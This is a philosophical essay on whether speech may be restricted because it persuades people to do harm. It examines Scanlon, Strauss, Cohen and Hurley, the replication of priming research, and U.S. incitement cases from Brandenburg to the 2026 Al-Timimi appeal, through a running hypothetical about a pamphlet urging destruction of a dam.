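Scanlon did not replace the principle with a theory based on democracy. In *Comment on Baker's autonomy and free speech*, he still ranks autonomy theories above democratic ones, which he considers their main rival. Elsewhere he gives the example of a state that bans the film *Brokeback Mountain* for presenting homosexuality favourably. The ban would be wrong even if no law about gay rights were under discussion, because people also have an interest in shaping their society's attitudes and in deciding how to live.

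Some readers suspect that Scanlon never really gave up autonomy. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and critics charge that this relies on the autonomous agents he had removed from his theory of free speech. They are partly right, because only people who can assess reasons for themselves can reasonably reject anything. But one can treat people as judges of reasons without holding that certain harms never count. The villagers, who are also judges of reasons, have a fairly good reason to reject a principle under which nobody may consider their deaths.

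### Villagers who read

In his 1972 argument, Scanlon said very little about citizens as possible victims of violence. Howard finds the resulting objection in work by Amdur, the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt (1989) and the philosopher Susan Brison (1998). The objection is that autonomous citizens know speech can inspire violence against them, and can coherently instruct their government to outlaw speech that does.

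The principle is too strong if citizens could grant even one narrow power to suppress persuasive speech without giving up their autonomy. The objection doesn't require everyone to want such a law.

Suppose a villager reads everything she can find about the river and is willing to believe that the dam was a mistake. She trusts her own judgment but doubts her neighbour's. She would like to keep her copy of the pamphlet and have somebody take his away. No decent law could do that, so she votes to ban the pamphlet for everyone.

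By doing so she gives up some control over her evidence. She can no longer read the case for destroying the dam, because officials removed it. Scanlon was right that this skews her evidence, but she knows what sort of argument is missing and why, and she agreed to do without it. Referees of anonymous papers accept something similar. An author's record is relevant to whether the results are reliable, yet referees let the editor withhold the name out of fairness to other authors, and nobody thinks they have stopped judging for themselves. The villager also doesn't need the pamphlet to work out that flooding her neighbours would be wrong, because she already has excellent evidence about that, none of it selected by officials.

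She would lose much more under a power to ban any argument for breaking the law, because King's letter from Birmingham would be banned along with the pamphlet. Scanlon's argument still works against such a power. But she could authorise a ban on publications that urge people to destroy something whose destruction would kill people. She would still be free to read that the dam is a crime, that the company lied about it, and that the law protecting it is unjust.

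Her neighbour, who votes against the ban, may object that he never agreed to it. Scanlon did say that a government may not impose on everyone the sort of arrangement a person might make with friends who screen what he reads. But those friends were protecting the person from his own mistakes, while this ban protects the villagers from somebody else's. The neighbour never agreed to the law against dynamite either. He can reply that that law gives him one more thing to consider, while the ban takes away something he could have considered. The other villagers should take this complaint seriously, but they have a complaint too, and the argument from autonomy doesn't show that his must always prevail.

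### Why speech and not other conduct?

Godfrey-Smith also discusses Brison's question of why theorists who defend free speech by appealing to autonomy think that autonomy rules out interference with speech but not with other things people do.

Suppose a law forbids a farmer from diverting a river onto his own fields. Losing the water may change his life far more than losing a pamphlet would. Yet people settle such disputes by comparing his needs with those of the farmers downstream, and nobody suggests that the harm downstream doesn't count.

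Scanlon's original reply would be that the farmer can still think whatever he likes about the law, whereas banning a pamphlet deprives its readers of material they could use to form their beliefs. Godfrey-Smith's version of the defense makes this explicit by appealing to people's freedom in forming beliefs rather than to respect for free choices in general. That broader principle would protect a heckler's choice to drown out a lecture as much as the lecturer's choice to give it.

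This explains why banning a pamphlet is a different kind of interference from forbidding a ditch, but not why it must always be worse. Even if freedom in forming beliefs is valuable, it may matter less than protecting a village.

### Scanlon without Kant

Godfrey-Smith keeps Scanlon's central idea but drops the theory of legitimate government, relying only on the special status of making up one's own mind. On this view, if people form bad beliefs and act on them, the state can target the acts but should leave alone the discussion in which they formed the beliefs.

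He combines this with an account of tolerance, developed with Ben Kerr, that defines tolerance as not interfering. The account starts with speech that may try to influence people but leaves them free to choose, such as a civil argument. People can then decide whether to interfere with such speech, and whether to interfere with those who interfere with it. The remark often attributed to Voltaire, that he disapproves of what you say but will defend to the death your right to say it, combines tolerance of the speech with intolerance of its suppression. The feminist writer Germaine Greer seems to have taken a different view. In 2015 more than three thousand people signed a petition against a lecture she was due to give at Cardiff University. Discussing it afterwards, she said that if people wanted to shut her up they should "go for it".

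Both attitudes are coherent, so the account of tolerance can't decide between them. Godfrey-Smith uses the idea he takes from Scanlon to support the Voltaire remark. If discussion deserves protection because people form their beliefs through it, there is reason to protect it from anyone who makes it impossible, including a crowd or an employer. This argument partly corrects the libertarian bias that Strauss admitted in his own principle. The argument would clearly apply if the water company sent men to burn down the stall where the author sells the pamphlet. Its implications are less clear if the company buys and pulps every copy, because Godfrey-Smith counts economic pressure as only a borderline form of interference.

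Godfrey-Smith answers the problem about advertising by treating commerce as a special setting with a heavier burden of honesty. He denies that this exception is arbitrary, since people trying to sell a car have different incentives from people discussing politics. But he would like to extend it from advertisements to some of the things people sell, including most pornography. An audience at Berkeley objected that people sell serious books too. If the author charges £2 for the pamphlet, it might become a commercial product. Godfrey-Smith replies that copyright law already gives books special treatment and that less protection doesn't mean none, though he says he isn't sure what the best approach is.

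His other exceptions include malicious and demonstrably false attacks on individuals, and rules about what people may say during trials and elections. He strongly opposes coercive measures against misinformation that results from honest error, because he thinks everybody, including officials, is "groping forward" on difficult subjects. He is less firm about deliberate lies.

Scanlon's question about whether the principle should hold however bad the consequences is harder to answer for this version, because its defender can no longer appeal to what autonomous citizens could authorise. Godfrey-Smith doesn't think he is obliged to balance autonomy against other considerations, since a person might reasonably hold to a broad principle despite pressure from particular cases. But he concedes that calls for balancing are hard to dismiss. He values freedom in forming beliefs for its own sake, but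 open discussion mainly as a means to it, and a means can fail in some circumstances. His instinct is to avoid case-by-case balancing as far as possible, partly because he doesn't trust the people who would do it and partly, he admits, because of temperament. He leaves open whether autonomy should be one consideration among many or something more fundamental.

This is a considerable retreat from 1972. The villagers' deaths can now count, at least in principle. The state can still go after the act, but that does little for the villagers if the act is a flood. Distrust of the people doing the balancing is also a different argument from respect for readers. Godfrey-Smith does show that someone can care a great deal about readers' freedom to make up their minds without first accepting Scanlon's account of political authority.

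### Balancing with the facts included

The philosopher Joshua Cohen doesn't think balancing is bad for free speech, even though an official can nearly always find something to weigh against it. In "Freedom of Expression" (1993; reprinted in Heyd's *Toleration*, 1996), he rejects both the claim that speech does no harm and the claim that its value always outweighs the harm. He thinks theories of autonomy often include the second claim, which commits their defenders to treating autonomy as the supreme human good. This view makes all speech equally important, and he remarks that if the protection for all of it is very high, "we will all have lots of listening to do". Many reasonable people, such as a nun who has taken a vow of obedience, also don't believe that autonomy is the supreme good.

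The interests Cohen wants to protect are much like Scanlon's. He adds a list of background facts about people and governments, which affect how the weighing is likely to come out. They include the following:

- People can change their minds when they hear reasons, so a reply to the pamphlet might work.
- People who are free to speak will reach different but reasonable views about what matters, so a quarrel over the dam needn't mean that anybody has gone wrong.
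- People will sometimes say false or hurtful things without meaning any harm.
- Penalties frighten people whose speech is harmless, such as the angler who writes for her fishing club.
- Powerful people dislike criticism and will use what means they have to avoid it.
- People tend to confuse what they would like others to do with what others ought to do.
- If the rules are vague, poor and powerless groups usually do badly under them.

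Suppose an official reads two hundred angry pamphlets a year, one of which will lead to an attack, and judges each correctly 95 percent of the time. The official will probably ban the dangerous pamphlet, along with about ten harmless ones. That may seem justified if enough people live below the dam, but Cohen's facts suggest that the mistakes won't be random. The official will most easily find danger in pamphlets that criticise the official's own department, and fewer people will write pamphlets the following year. So even an honest official who weighed every case separately would ban too many.

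Cohen concludes that governments should bind themselves to a strong presumption against restricting speech because of its content, with weaker protection only for a few categories defined in advance, such as commercial advertising and direct incitement. Most of the balancing then happens when people choose the rules. According to Cohen, Justice Hugo Black took a similar view of the First Amendment, holding that its framers had done all the necessary balancing when they wrote that Congress "shall make no law" abridging the freedom of speech.

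This answers part of the objection about unlimited harm. A rule can forbid officials to consider something that its makers considered. A football referee may not award a goal because one side played better, although the people who wrote the rules presumably wanted the better side to win. Similarly, a legislature could count the deaths that persuasion sometimes causes, decide that officials would do more damage by censoring speech to prevent those deaths, and adopt something very like the Millian principle. But it would have to reconsider if there were enough deaths, or if officials became much better at judging pamphlets.

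Balancing also changes what may count in favour of a restriction. Cohen gives what he calls a "pallid" endorsement to a Stanford University harassment rule that has since been overturned in court. The rule covered only speech that was intended to insult people on grounds such as race or sex, was addressed directly to them, and used words commonly understood to convey hatred. A student could still tell a class that the Holocaust was a fraud. Scanlon's 1972 principle would allow a legislature to enact such a rule, because a racial insult can hurt its target without persuading anybody. But Cohen says that such rules also aim to prevent an environment in which discrimination seems reasonable. Cohen can count that harm in favour of the rule, but Scanlon's 1972 principle excludes it to the extent that it comes about through persuasion, as it largely does.

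### A presumption, not a prohibition

The victims' objection defeats the absolute principle. If the villagers can authorise even one narrow ban without ceasing to judge for themselves, then the danger that a pamphlet will persuade someone is sometimes a reason to suppress it, contrary to the principle. Once that danger counts, defenders have no good answer to the question about unlimited harm. The advertising examples are less serious, because one could confine the principle to discussion of public affairs and let the inspector regulate claims about arthritis cures. Brison's question shows only that defenders have to say how important freedom in forming beliefs is. Scanlon's complaint about the word "autonomy" doesn't affect the interest in making up one's own mind, which he never stopped recognising.

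A strong presumption against restricting speech because it might persuade someone to do harm can still be defended against these objections. Strauss's principle was already roughly a presumption of this kind, and even the 1972 principle was closer to one than it seemed, because it made an exception for emergencies.

In practice a presumption may protect the pamphlet almost as well as a prohibition would. The reader took a month to act, which left time to publish a reply and put a guard on the dam. Officials who had done neither could hardly claim that the danger forced them to seize the copies. A presumption wouldn't quite rule out the magistrate's £5,000 fine for littering with the pamphlet, but the magistrate would have to show that the danger was very serious and that no milder measure, such as paying for a night watchman, would have reduced it.

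## What if the speech does not work through the hearer's judgment?

Like the two principles, a presumption in favour of persuasive speech depends on hearers assessing what they hear. The man who attacked the dam spent a month thinking about the pamphlet. But speech can also influence people who don't assess any reasons, or who assess something the speaker made up. It isn't obvious that hearers' judgment is a reason to protect such speech.

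Suppose there are three versions of the pamphlet. The first contains a sound argument. In the second, the author adds that everyone has left the valley below the dam, despite knowing that the villages are full. The third is a film without narration, in which handsome saboteurs blow up the dam in slow motion to stirring music.

### The empty valley

A lie still works through the reader's judgment. The reader reasons that the dam does harm, that petitions have failed and that nobody will get hurt, and concludes that the attack is justified. His reasoning may be quite good, but it relies on something false that the author told him.

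Read strictly, Scanlon's 1972 principle protects this lie, because officials who suppress the claim about the valley assume the same authority over readers whether the author is lying or mistaken. Strauss's principle would protect an honest mistake but not this lie, because a liar manipulates readers as a censor does. Varat observes in *Deception and the First Amendment* (2006) that autonomy theories tend to support restrictions on deception, at least when the purpose is to preserve the autonomy of the people deceived.

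Harvard Political Review's *The Persuasion Principle in Campus Speech* summarises Strauss's view by treating false statements of fact purely as deception. This overlooks honest mistakes. Suppose the author relied on an old census and believed that the last family had moved out. She has misled the reader but hasn't manipulated him, so the comparison with censorship fails, although the villagers are in just as much danger. A government that followed Strauss's reasoning would have to find out what she knew.

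Strauss still seems right about the deliberate lie. The reader never meant to drown anyone, so he has as much reason as the villagers to want someone to stop the lie. Scanlon's worry about official authority is weak when anyone can check the disputed claim by driving to the valley, but much stronger when the claim is that the company despises the valley or that the river will never recover.

In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to falsely claim to hold the Congressional Medal of Honor. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had made that claim at a public meeting. The Court ruled against the law even though, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Distrust, Negative First Amendment Theory, and the Regulation of Lies*, all the parties agreed that it neither punished nor discouraged any valuable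 speech. Four justices feared a government that could "compile a list of subjects about which false statements are punishable", and compared it to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

Still, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *When Are Lies Constitutionally Protected?* reports that American lower courts have generally allowed penalties for lies about other people's products, having a particular degree, and a candidate's own credentials, though *Alvarez* may have undermined some of these rulings. A court can usually check such facts without taking sides in a political dispute. In the same way, it could check whether a valley is inhabited.

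### Desires that nobody argued for

Autonomy-based defenses of speech apply most clearly to expression that gives people reasons, which they are entitled to evaluate for themselves. But the philosopher Danny Scoccia wrote in *Can liberals support a ban on violent pornography?* (1996) that violent pornography may alter "its users' desires or beliefs by nonpersuasive means". A man might acquire, through something like subliminal suggestion, a taste for violence that would horrify him if he noticed it. Suppressing the pornography might then be consistent with respecting him as a listener, because the pornography never engaged his judgment. Howard uses this argument against autonomy-based defenses of hate speech.

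By 1978 Scanlon held a similar view. Susan Hurley, in *Bypassing conscious control* (2006), quotes his remark that we would think very differently about free expression if we saw ourselves as "helplessly absorbing as a belief every proposition we heard expressed". He worried about subliminal advertising, which might make people think they had reasons they didn't have, or even give them new desires.

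The Millian principle is poorly suited to such speech. Its clause about persuaded acts covers any act that speech leads people to think worth doing, whatever the means. Suppose the film gives a viewer a craving to see a dam burst, and the craving makes an attack seem worthwhile. Taken literally, the clause protects the film. But Scanlon's argument for the clause relied on citizens' need for considerations that help them decide what to do, and a craving induced by someone else isn't one of those. The clause therefore protects more speech than his argument supports. Strauss avoids this problem because giving someone a craving isn't persuasion in his sense.

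Scoccia's argument has its own difficulty, because the viewer with the best complaint about how he acquired a new desire is the one who would be horrified by it. A viewer who noticed the same desire and was delighted with it would have less to complain about, but he is probably more dangerous. To justify stopping him, the government needs to appeal to the harm he might do to others.

### Experiments on imitation

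Hurley appeals to those people. Her argument is about the harm that audiences of violent entertainment do to third parties, so she insists that it is not paternalistic. The argument relies on two groups of experiments.

In one study of violence on screen, researchers assessed the aggressiveness of delinquent boys living in an institution, then showed them either violent or non-violent films for several nights. The boys who watched the violent films behaved more violently in daily life afterwards, especially those who had scored low for aggression at the start. A longer study followed boys from the age of eight. Those who watched more violence at eight tended to be more aggressive ten years later, but aggression at eight did not strongly predict watching violence later, which suggests that the viewing contributed to the aggression rather than the reverse. The boys who had liked violent programmes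 most at eight were also the most likely to have a conviction for a serious crime by thirty.

Other experiments tested whether people copy what they perceive without meaning to. Researchers told adults to point to their nose when they heard "nose" and to a lamp when they heard "lamp". They did this perfectly until the experimenter began pointing to the wrong thing. Then they made mistakes, tending to copy the experimenter. In another study, participants worked on a task with someone who kept rubbing her foot. They rubbed their own feet more, without noticing that they were copying her.

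The most striking results came from priming, in which experimenters expose people to a word or idea and then measure an apparently unrelated behaviour. People became slower after exposure to words associated with old age, such as "grey" and "bingo". In a study by Ap Dijksterhuis and Ad van Knippenberg (1998), participants who had thought about college professors answered more general knowledge questions correctly than a control group, and those who had thought about football hooligans answered fewer.

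Hurley concluded that people tend to imitate what they see or imagine, including aggression. Someone who sincerely disapproves of violence could therefore become more violent by watching it, without knowing why.

### Did the findings hold up?

Hurley called the priming results "highly robust". She died in 2007, before other psychologists had made much effort to repeat them. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment that used words about old age, measuring walking speed with infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch, and found that the words had no effect. In a second experiment, participants who had seen the words walked more slowly only when the people running the session expected them to. In 2018 Michael O'Donnell and colleagues reported results from 23 laboratories and nearly 4,500 participants for the experiment on professors and hooligans. They found a gap of 0.14 percentage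 points between the two groups, compared with about 13 in the original study.

The findings about copying movements have held up better. Psychologists still regularly find, for instance, that people are slower to lift one finger while watching somebody lift a different one. But this is far from showing that people automatically act out any character they think about.

The research on media violence was already controversial when Hurley wrote. She reported a strong consensus that media violence increases aggression, which six American medical and psychological associations had endorsed in 2000. The Nation's *Screen Rage* describes the dissent of Jonathan Freedman, a University of Toronto psychologist who reviewed the studies and denied that they had proved any harm. Later work on video games hasn't settled the dispute. In 2018 Anna Prescott and colleagues combined 24 studies of about 17,000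 young people and found that those who played violent games became slightly more physically aggressive over time. A year later, Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein found no link between violent games and aggression among about a thousand British teenagers, using an analysis they had specified in advance. There may well be a small effect on things like fighting at school, but it would be far less dangerous than dynamite.

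### The argument from automatic behaviour

Moles Velazquez used the same kind of psychology in an article related to the thesis, *Autonomy, free speech and automatic behaviour* (2007). If something in people's surroundings triggers an automatic response, keeping them away from the trigger is one plausible way to prevent it. Concern for autonomy can then count in favour of controlling people's exposure to some speech, though other reasons may outweigh it. In the thesis, Moles Velazquez applies this to racist speech, which may strengthen stereotypes that affect how people treat one another in ways they don't fully control.

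The argument against the two principles can be set out in four steps:

1. The principles tell governments to disregard certain harms because those harms come about through hearers' own assessment of reasons.
2. When speech causes harm in some other way, listener autonomy gives governments no reason to disregard it.
3. Much of what people do in response to speech is automatic, and they often don't know what prompted it.
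4. Governments may therefore count much of the harm that speech causes. The more human action is automatic, the less speech the principles cover.

Someone who accepts this argument may still oppose censorship, because other considerations can outweigh a harm that counts. Hurley recommends no particular law and allows that great art may be worth some violence. She thinks speech deserves extra protection only to the extent that the reasons for protecting speech apply to it. On her view, the more protection speech deserves, the more expected harm it takes to justify restricting it. Restricting a political argument would require a very high probability of catastrophe, but much less would justify restricting a violent thriller. Moles Velazquez goes further than Hurley by treating autonomy as a reason to restrict some speech.

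The second step is hard to dispute, so the argument depends mostly on the third. Even if all the experiments had held up, that step would need better support. *Media Violence and Freedom of Speech* (2008), a reply to Hurley, objects that the data don't show a strong enough connection between watching violence and non-autonomously copying criminal violence. This is a good objection, because a boy who fights more after a week of violent films may be imitating them unconsciously, or he may have concluded from them that fighting works. The second explanation involves his judgment, although he has used it badly, and a study that only counts fights can't distinguish the two. Hurley assumes for the sake of argument that automatic influence alone does significant harm.

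The reply also objects that nobody can identify the susceptible viewers in advance. This objection is less convincing, since governments took lead out of petrol without knowing which children the lead would harm.

It is also hard to believe that anyone could attack a dam automatically. Hurley notes that engaging in an activity with its own goal can override the tendency to imitate, and the attacker has to buy dynamite and study the access road. The research would apply better to a viewer who punches someone outside the cinema. A film might still influence viewers more slowly, by teaching them what the psychologist Rowell Huesmann called scripts, routines for behaviour that later come to mind readily. It could give someone the idea of an attack without his knowing where the idea came from, but he would still have time during the preparations to judge whether it was a good one.

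### A photograph on the cover

The sound version of the pamphlet would not be a purely rational influence either. Suppose its cover has a photograph of a church tower sticking out of the reservoir, and each section ends with the words "We signed the petition." Readers will probably be angrier than if they had read the argument alone.

The photograph is evidence that people used to live there, and anger may be a reasonable response to it, so the readers' anger doesn't mean that the author has bypassed their judgment. Repetition can wear readers down, but it can also help them follow an argument. Some readers will still feel more strongly than the evidence warrants. But if officials could act whenever speech influenced people partly by non-rational means, they could ban this pamphlet and almost everything else that is well written.

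In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had gone into a Los Angeles courthouse wearing a jacket with a vulgar slogan against the military draft. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that words are "often chosen as much for their emotive as their cognitive force". He doubted that a government could forbid particular words without a substantial risk of also suppressing ideas.

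Hurley recognises that a film can engage viewers' judgment and bypass it at the same time. Her example is *The Matrix*, which has inspired a number of philosophical essays and also contains a lot of sunglasses, black leather and violence. The characters could wear tweed without changing the film's ideas, and she suggests asking whether the violence is equally dispensable. But this "black leather test" only identifies what a work could lose without losing its ideas. The pamphlet's argument would survive without the photograph, and also without its jokes and well-written sentences. If a censor removed everything the argument could survive without, only a list of premises would remain, and few people would read it to the end.

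Hurley would not apply the test to the pamphlet, because she thinks political argument deserves strong protection. She says the same of violent news, even though reports of a celebrity's suicide seem to lead to more suicides in the following month. News is meant to report the truth, and voters need it. The dam film is harder to classify. It is entertainment, but showing people destroying a hated public dam is also a comment on the dam.

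### People who fail to reflect

Simpson's point that people have little control over their beliefs raises a problem even for sound arguments. Someone who understands the evidence that the dam is killing the river will believe that it is, whether they want to or not. If the principles exclude speech whenever hearers don't choose their response, then the principles cover no speech.

A better way to distinguish persuasion from other influences is to ask whether the result would change if the reasons did. If the reader learned that the company had agreed to remove the dam, he would presumably stop thinking he had to blow it up. A viewer with a craving to see a dam burst might still have it after hearing the same news. Neither chose his state of mind, but only the reader's depends on what he believes the facts are.

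Viewers can also be responsible for not thinking about what they have watched. Simpson argues that people want credit for their good beliefs, so it is fair to hold them accountable for their bad ones. People would also have less incentive to be careful and curious if nobody got credit for believing what is true. Hurley points out that people sign contracts, marry and commit crimes under influences that compromise their autonomy, and others still hold them accountable. So the viewer can't excuse the attack by saying that the film's music influenced them.

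His responsibility doesn't protect the film, just as the reader's choice didn't clear the pamphlet's author of blame. But hearers who don't reflect are different from hearers who can't. If what matters is people's standing to judge for themselves, they still have it when they are too lazy or too excited to use it, and a government that banned speech because its audience wasn't thinking hard enough would disregard it. On this view the principles cover much emotional and sloppy persuasion. They don't cover speech that gives hearers no real chance to assess it, such as a message flashed on a screen too quickly for anyone to notice or, for a different reason, a false alarm that starts a panic.

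Similarly, Hurley doubts that counter-speech arguing against violence can do much about an influence people are unaware of, but thinks it might help to tell them about the influence so that they can guard against it. Such warnings would be milder than suppression, but they would have to be accurate. A government that had warned the public in 2006 about the word "bingo" would later have had to correct the warning.

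### Who would classify the film?

Officials would need evidence that this film influences viewers non-rationally and leads to serious harm before they could restrict it on that ground. Most research looks at violent films or games in general and measures average effects on large groups. Researchers could show this film to volunteers and measure how long a blast of noise they then give a stranger, but if one viewer in a million went on to attack a dam, no experiment of a practical size would detect it.

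Hurley replies that conclusive proof isn't necessary. If a film has little claim to special protection, a significant probability of serious harm may be enough, and even a small effect matters when ten million people are watching. Governments treat many other risks this way. But a standard low enough to cover the dam film might also cover much other speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that the studies hadn't shown that the games cause minors to act aggressively. He added that an expert whose research the state relied on had admitted that the same effects appear when children watch Bugs Bunny cartoons.

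Officials would also be classifying speech about themselves. People tend to think their own side gives reasons and the other side manipulates. An advertisement in which children paddle happily in the reservoir works in much the same way as the film, but an official whose department owns the dam may see only a pleasant advertisement. Hurley herself expects governments to abuse such a power, for instance by banning films about the horrors of war on the grounds that their violence is dangerous. She suggests lawsuits or industry self-regulation as alternatives, though she admits that lawsuits might just move the power to the courts.

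Any such classification assumes that those who govern have a capacity for independent judgment that everyone else lacks. Simpson suggests that censorship may offend people's dignity because it implies this, falsely. If watching violence makes people violent without their knowledge, censors should worry about its effect on them too, since they watch more of it than anyone.

Some of these problems disappear if the law prohibits a technique instead of asking officials to judge each work's influence. A ban on images too brief to notice would apply equally to the film and to the water company's advertisement, and an inspector could enforce it by counting frames, regardless of their views on dams. A similar rule about stirring music or handsome saboteurs would hardly be possible. The ban would not affect the dam film unless it contained hidden images, because viewers can see the slow motion and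 hear the music, and can ask themselves afterwards why they came away wanting to commit sabotage.

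## When may persuasive speech be stopped all the same?

Suppose the pamphlet's author stands outside the dam's control room and reads the pamphlet aloud to sixty angry people with crowbars. She gives them the same reasons she gave the reader who took a month to think them over. Most people would let the police stop her before she finished, including many who would never let them seize the printed copies.

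The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes external limits on free speech, which balance it against other values, from internal limits, which come from the values that justify free speech. If the police may stop the reading because the crowd is in no state to judge it, the limit is internal, and a defender of listener autonomy can accept it without giving up that principle. If they may stop it because villagers might drown, the limit is external, and the defender has to explain why the same danger doesn't justify seizing the pamphlet.

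### The corn dealer

Mill thought the press should be free to circulate the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor. But he let the law punish anyone who delivered it "to an excited mob assembled before the house of a corn dealer". He allowed the same punishment for handing it round the mob on a placard, so the distinction isn't between speech and print. It doesn't depend on truth either, since a dealer who hoards grain in a famine may really be starving the poor.

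The difference seems to be time. Someone who reads an attack on corn dealers can argue with a neighbour, hear the dealer's side or go to work before doing anything about it, while a mob already at the dealer's door can act at once. Time could matter because hearers need it to reflect or because opponents need it to reply, and these are separate explanations.

Suppose the fishing club has debated the dam every Tuesday for a year and has twice invited the water company's engineers. At the last meeting, one member sums up the case for destroying the dam so well that the others vote to do it that night, and they leave ten minutes later. Nobody has time to answer the speech, but its hearers have reflected more than most voters do. The exception therefore covers this speech if it is for speech that nobody can answer in time, but not if it is for hearers who can't reflect.

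The explanation about replies fits badly with Scanlon's 1972 view. According to that explanation, coercion is wrong when counter-speech makes it unnecessary, but permissible when there is no time for counter-speech. That makes the danger a reason for stopping the speaker all along. Under the Millian principle, the danger that people will be convinced is not a reason to stop a speaker, even when there is no time to reply. To stop the reading without giving up the principle, one has to show that something is wrong with the hearers' ability to judge.

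### A false cry of fire

On Christmas Eve 1913, somebody falsely shouted "fire" at a party for the families of striking miners in Calumet, Michigan, and seventy-three people, most of them children, died in the crush on the stairs. Read literally, the Millian principle forbids a government to count those deaths as a reason for punishing the person who shouted, because they resulted from people believing the shout and acting on it.

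Scanlon did not accept that result. He treated the false cry as a case in which circumstances have reduced people's capacity for rational deliberation. His argument about authority concerned citizens who can weigh what they hear, and people in a packed hall can't do that while everyone is running for the stairs. Three features of the case make a law against the cry acceptable even to people who insist on judging for themselves:

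- The circumstances impair everyone. Sensible people run too, so the law doesn't single out some citizens as too foolish to hear things.
- Nobody disputes the harm. The people in the hall don't want to be trampled, and they would say so at any calmer moment.
- The law takes almost nothing from anyone's evidence. It applies only while the crowd is in the building, and anyone who thinks the exits are unsafe can tell an usher or write to the newspaper.

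The law is therefore like someone with a weakness for pyramid schemes asking friends to screen their investment brochures. In both cases, people know about a particular weakness in advance and can accept a narrow protection against it.

The crowd outside the control room differs from the people who hear the false cry. Anger may well impair the crowd's judgment, but these people have come to break the dam and don't agree that breaking it would be a harm. They might say the same the next morning, once rested. Silencing the author also removes an opinion on a public question, which silencing the false cry does not. The law against the cry protects the people who hear it, while the police at the dam protect other people.

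Anger doesn't abolish choice either. Courts convict rioters and don't accept the behavior of the rest of the crowd as a defense. People in a mob can go home, and some usually do. If weakened judgment alone were enough to set the principle aside, grief, drunkenness or youth might be enough too. Listener autonomy permits the police to stop the reading only if the crowd has lost its ability to assess what it hears, as people in a panic have. That is doubtful in most crowds, and the better reason for stopping the reading is the danger to the people who live below the dam.

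### A rally on a farm

American law makes imminence central to its rule on incitement, and Strauss thinks the persuasion principle explains why. As the Harvard Political Review summarises his view, speech that produces immediate lawbreaking bypasses "the rational processes of deliberation" and so isn't persuasion.

The U.S. Supreme Court established the rule in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). In the summer of 1964, Clarence Brandenburg, who led a Ku Klux Klan group in Ohio, invited a Cincinnati television reporter to a rally on a farm. The Court's opinion describes films of twelve hooded figures, some with guns, burning a cross with nobody else present except the reporter and a cameraman. Brandenburg said that if the president, Congress and the Supreme Court went on suppressing white people, "it's possible that there might have to be some revengeance taken", and announced that four hundred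 thousand people would march on Congress. An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to between one and ten years in prison.

The justices unanimously reversed the conviction because Ohio's law did not distinguish advocacy from incitement to imminent lawless action. Under their test, a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if it is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so.

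The short opinion bases these conditions on precedent, not on a theory of free speech. One of the earlier decisions it relies on distinguished teaching that violence is morally right from "preparing a group for violent action and steeling it to such action".

The likelihood condition exists because words that nobody will act on do no harm of this kind, and it has little to do with respect for hearers. By itself, it would make more convincing speech easier to punish, which is the opposite of what Strauss wants.

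The purpose condition protects speakers, such as the visitor in the provocative shirt, and doesn't come from listener autonomy either. Kendrick (2016) collects statements, going back to 1919, in which the Supreme Court justified restrictions on speech by the harm the words might cause. The condition doesn't follow from that concern, because words can be just as dangerous when the speaker means well. Hearers have no reason to complain about the condition, since it leaves them more to read.

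Only imminence could plausibly come from listener autonomy, and it does so only when there is too little time for hearers to think.

### How courts have used the test

The Supreme Court soon applied the imminence requirement strictly. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), police were clearing a street after an antiwar demonstration when Gregory Hess said loudly that the protesters would take it "later" or "again" (witnesses disagreed about the word). The Court threw out his conviction because at worst he had recommended breaking the law at some indefinite time. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), Charles Evers, who led a boycott of white merchants in Mississippi, had warned black residents that boycott-breakers would have their necks broken. The Court refused to hold Evers liable for the violence that followed, noting that it came weeks or months after the speech.

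In *United States of America v. Ali Al-Timimi*, decided in January 2026, Judge Wynn (2026) describes a gathering at a house in Virginia five days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Ali Al-Timimi, a lecturer at a local Islamic centre, told a group of young men to leave the United States and join the mujahideen. He encouraged them to train with Lashkar-e-Taiba, a group in Pakistan with a militant wing, and said it was obligatory to defend Afghanistan.

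The evidence that speech persuaded someone is rarely this clear. Yong Kwon, the host, had paid the rent on his apartment two days before the talk because he had no plans to travel. Right after the talk he ordered coats suited to the climate at the camps, and the next day he and Mahmood Hasan applied for visas. Another man, who had become "shaky" about going, decided to go. Several of the men later trained with weapons, including rocket-propelled grenades, but none reached a battlefield. Hasan testified that Al-Timimi had inspired him but "didn't make" him do anything, which is very close to Scanlon's account of one adult taking another's advice.

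A jury convicted Al-Timimi on all ten counts in 2005, and he received a life sentence. In 2024 the trial court vacated three of the convictions for reasons unrelated to speech. The appeals court has now ordered acquittals on the rest. Wynn concluded that the talk, however offensive, urged no concrete criminal plan and gave no operational assistance for any particular offense.

Both Scanlon's principle and Strauss's support this result for the talk itself. It is a little less obvious for the advice Al-Timimi gave three days later, when Kwon and Hasan told him over lunch that they were leaving. He advised them to carry nothing suspicious, and to act scared and ask for their lawyers and their mothers if anyone stopped them at the airport. They had already decided to go, so his advice was more help with the journey than a reason to make it. Reasons and means are hard to separate in such a case,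 and Scanlon's principle would not protect advice that actually helped them commit a crime.

The court also drew a line that listener autonomy can't explain. Law360's *4th Circ. Frees Man Convicted For Speech After 9/11* reports that the judges contrasted Al-Timimi with Sheikh Omar Abdel Rahman, who told someone to turn his rifle on the Egyptian president Hosni Mubarak during a visit planned for 1993. American law treats soliciting a specific crime as a separate exception, which applies even if the crime isn't imminent. But a man told to shoot a particular president can think it over as carefully as a man told to fight abroad. Scanlon protected the adviser who recommends robbing one named bank. If the specific target matters, it is because a specific request makes the harm more likely and the speaker's purpose clearer.

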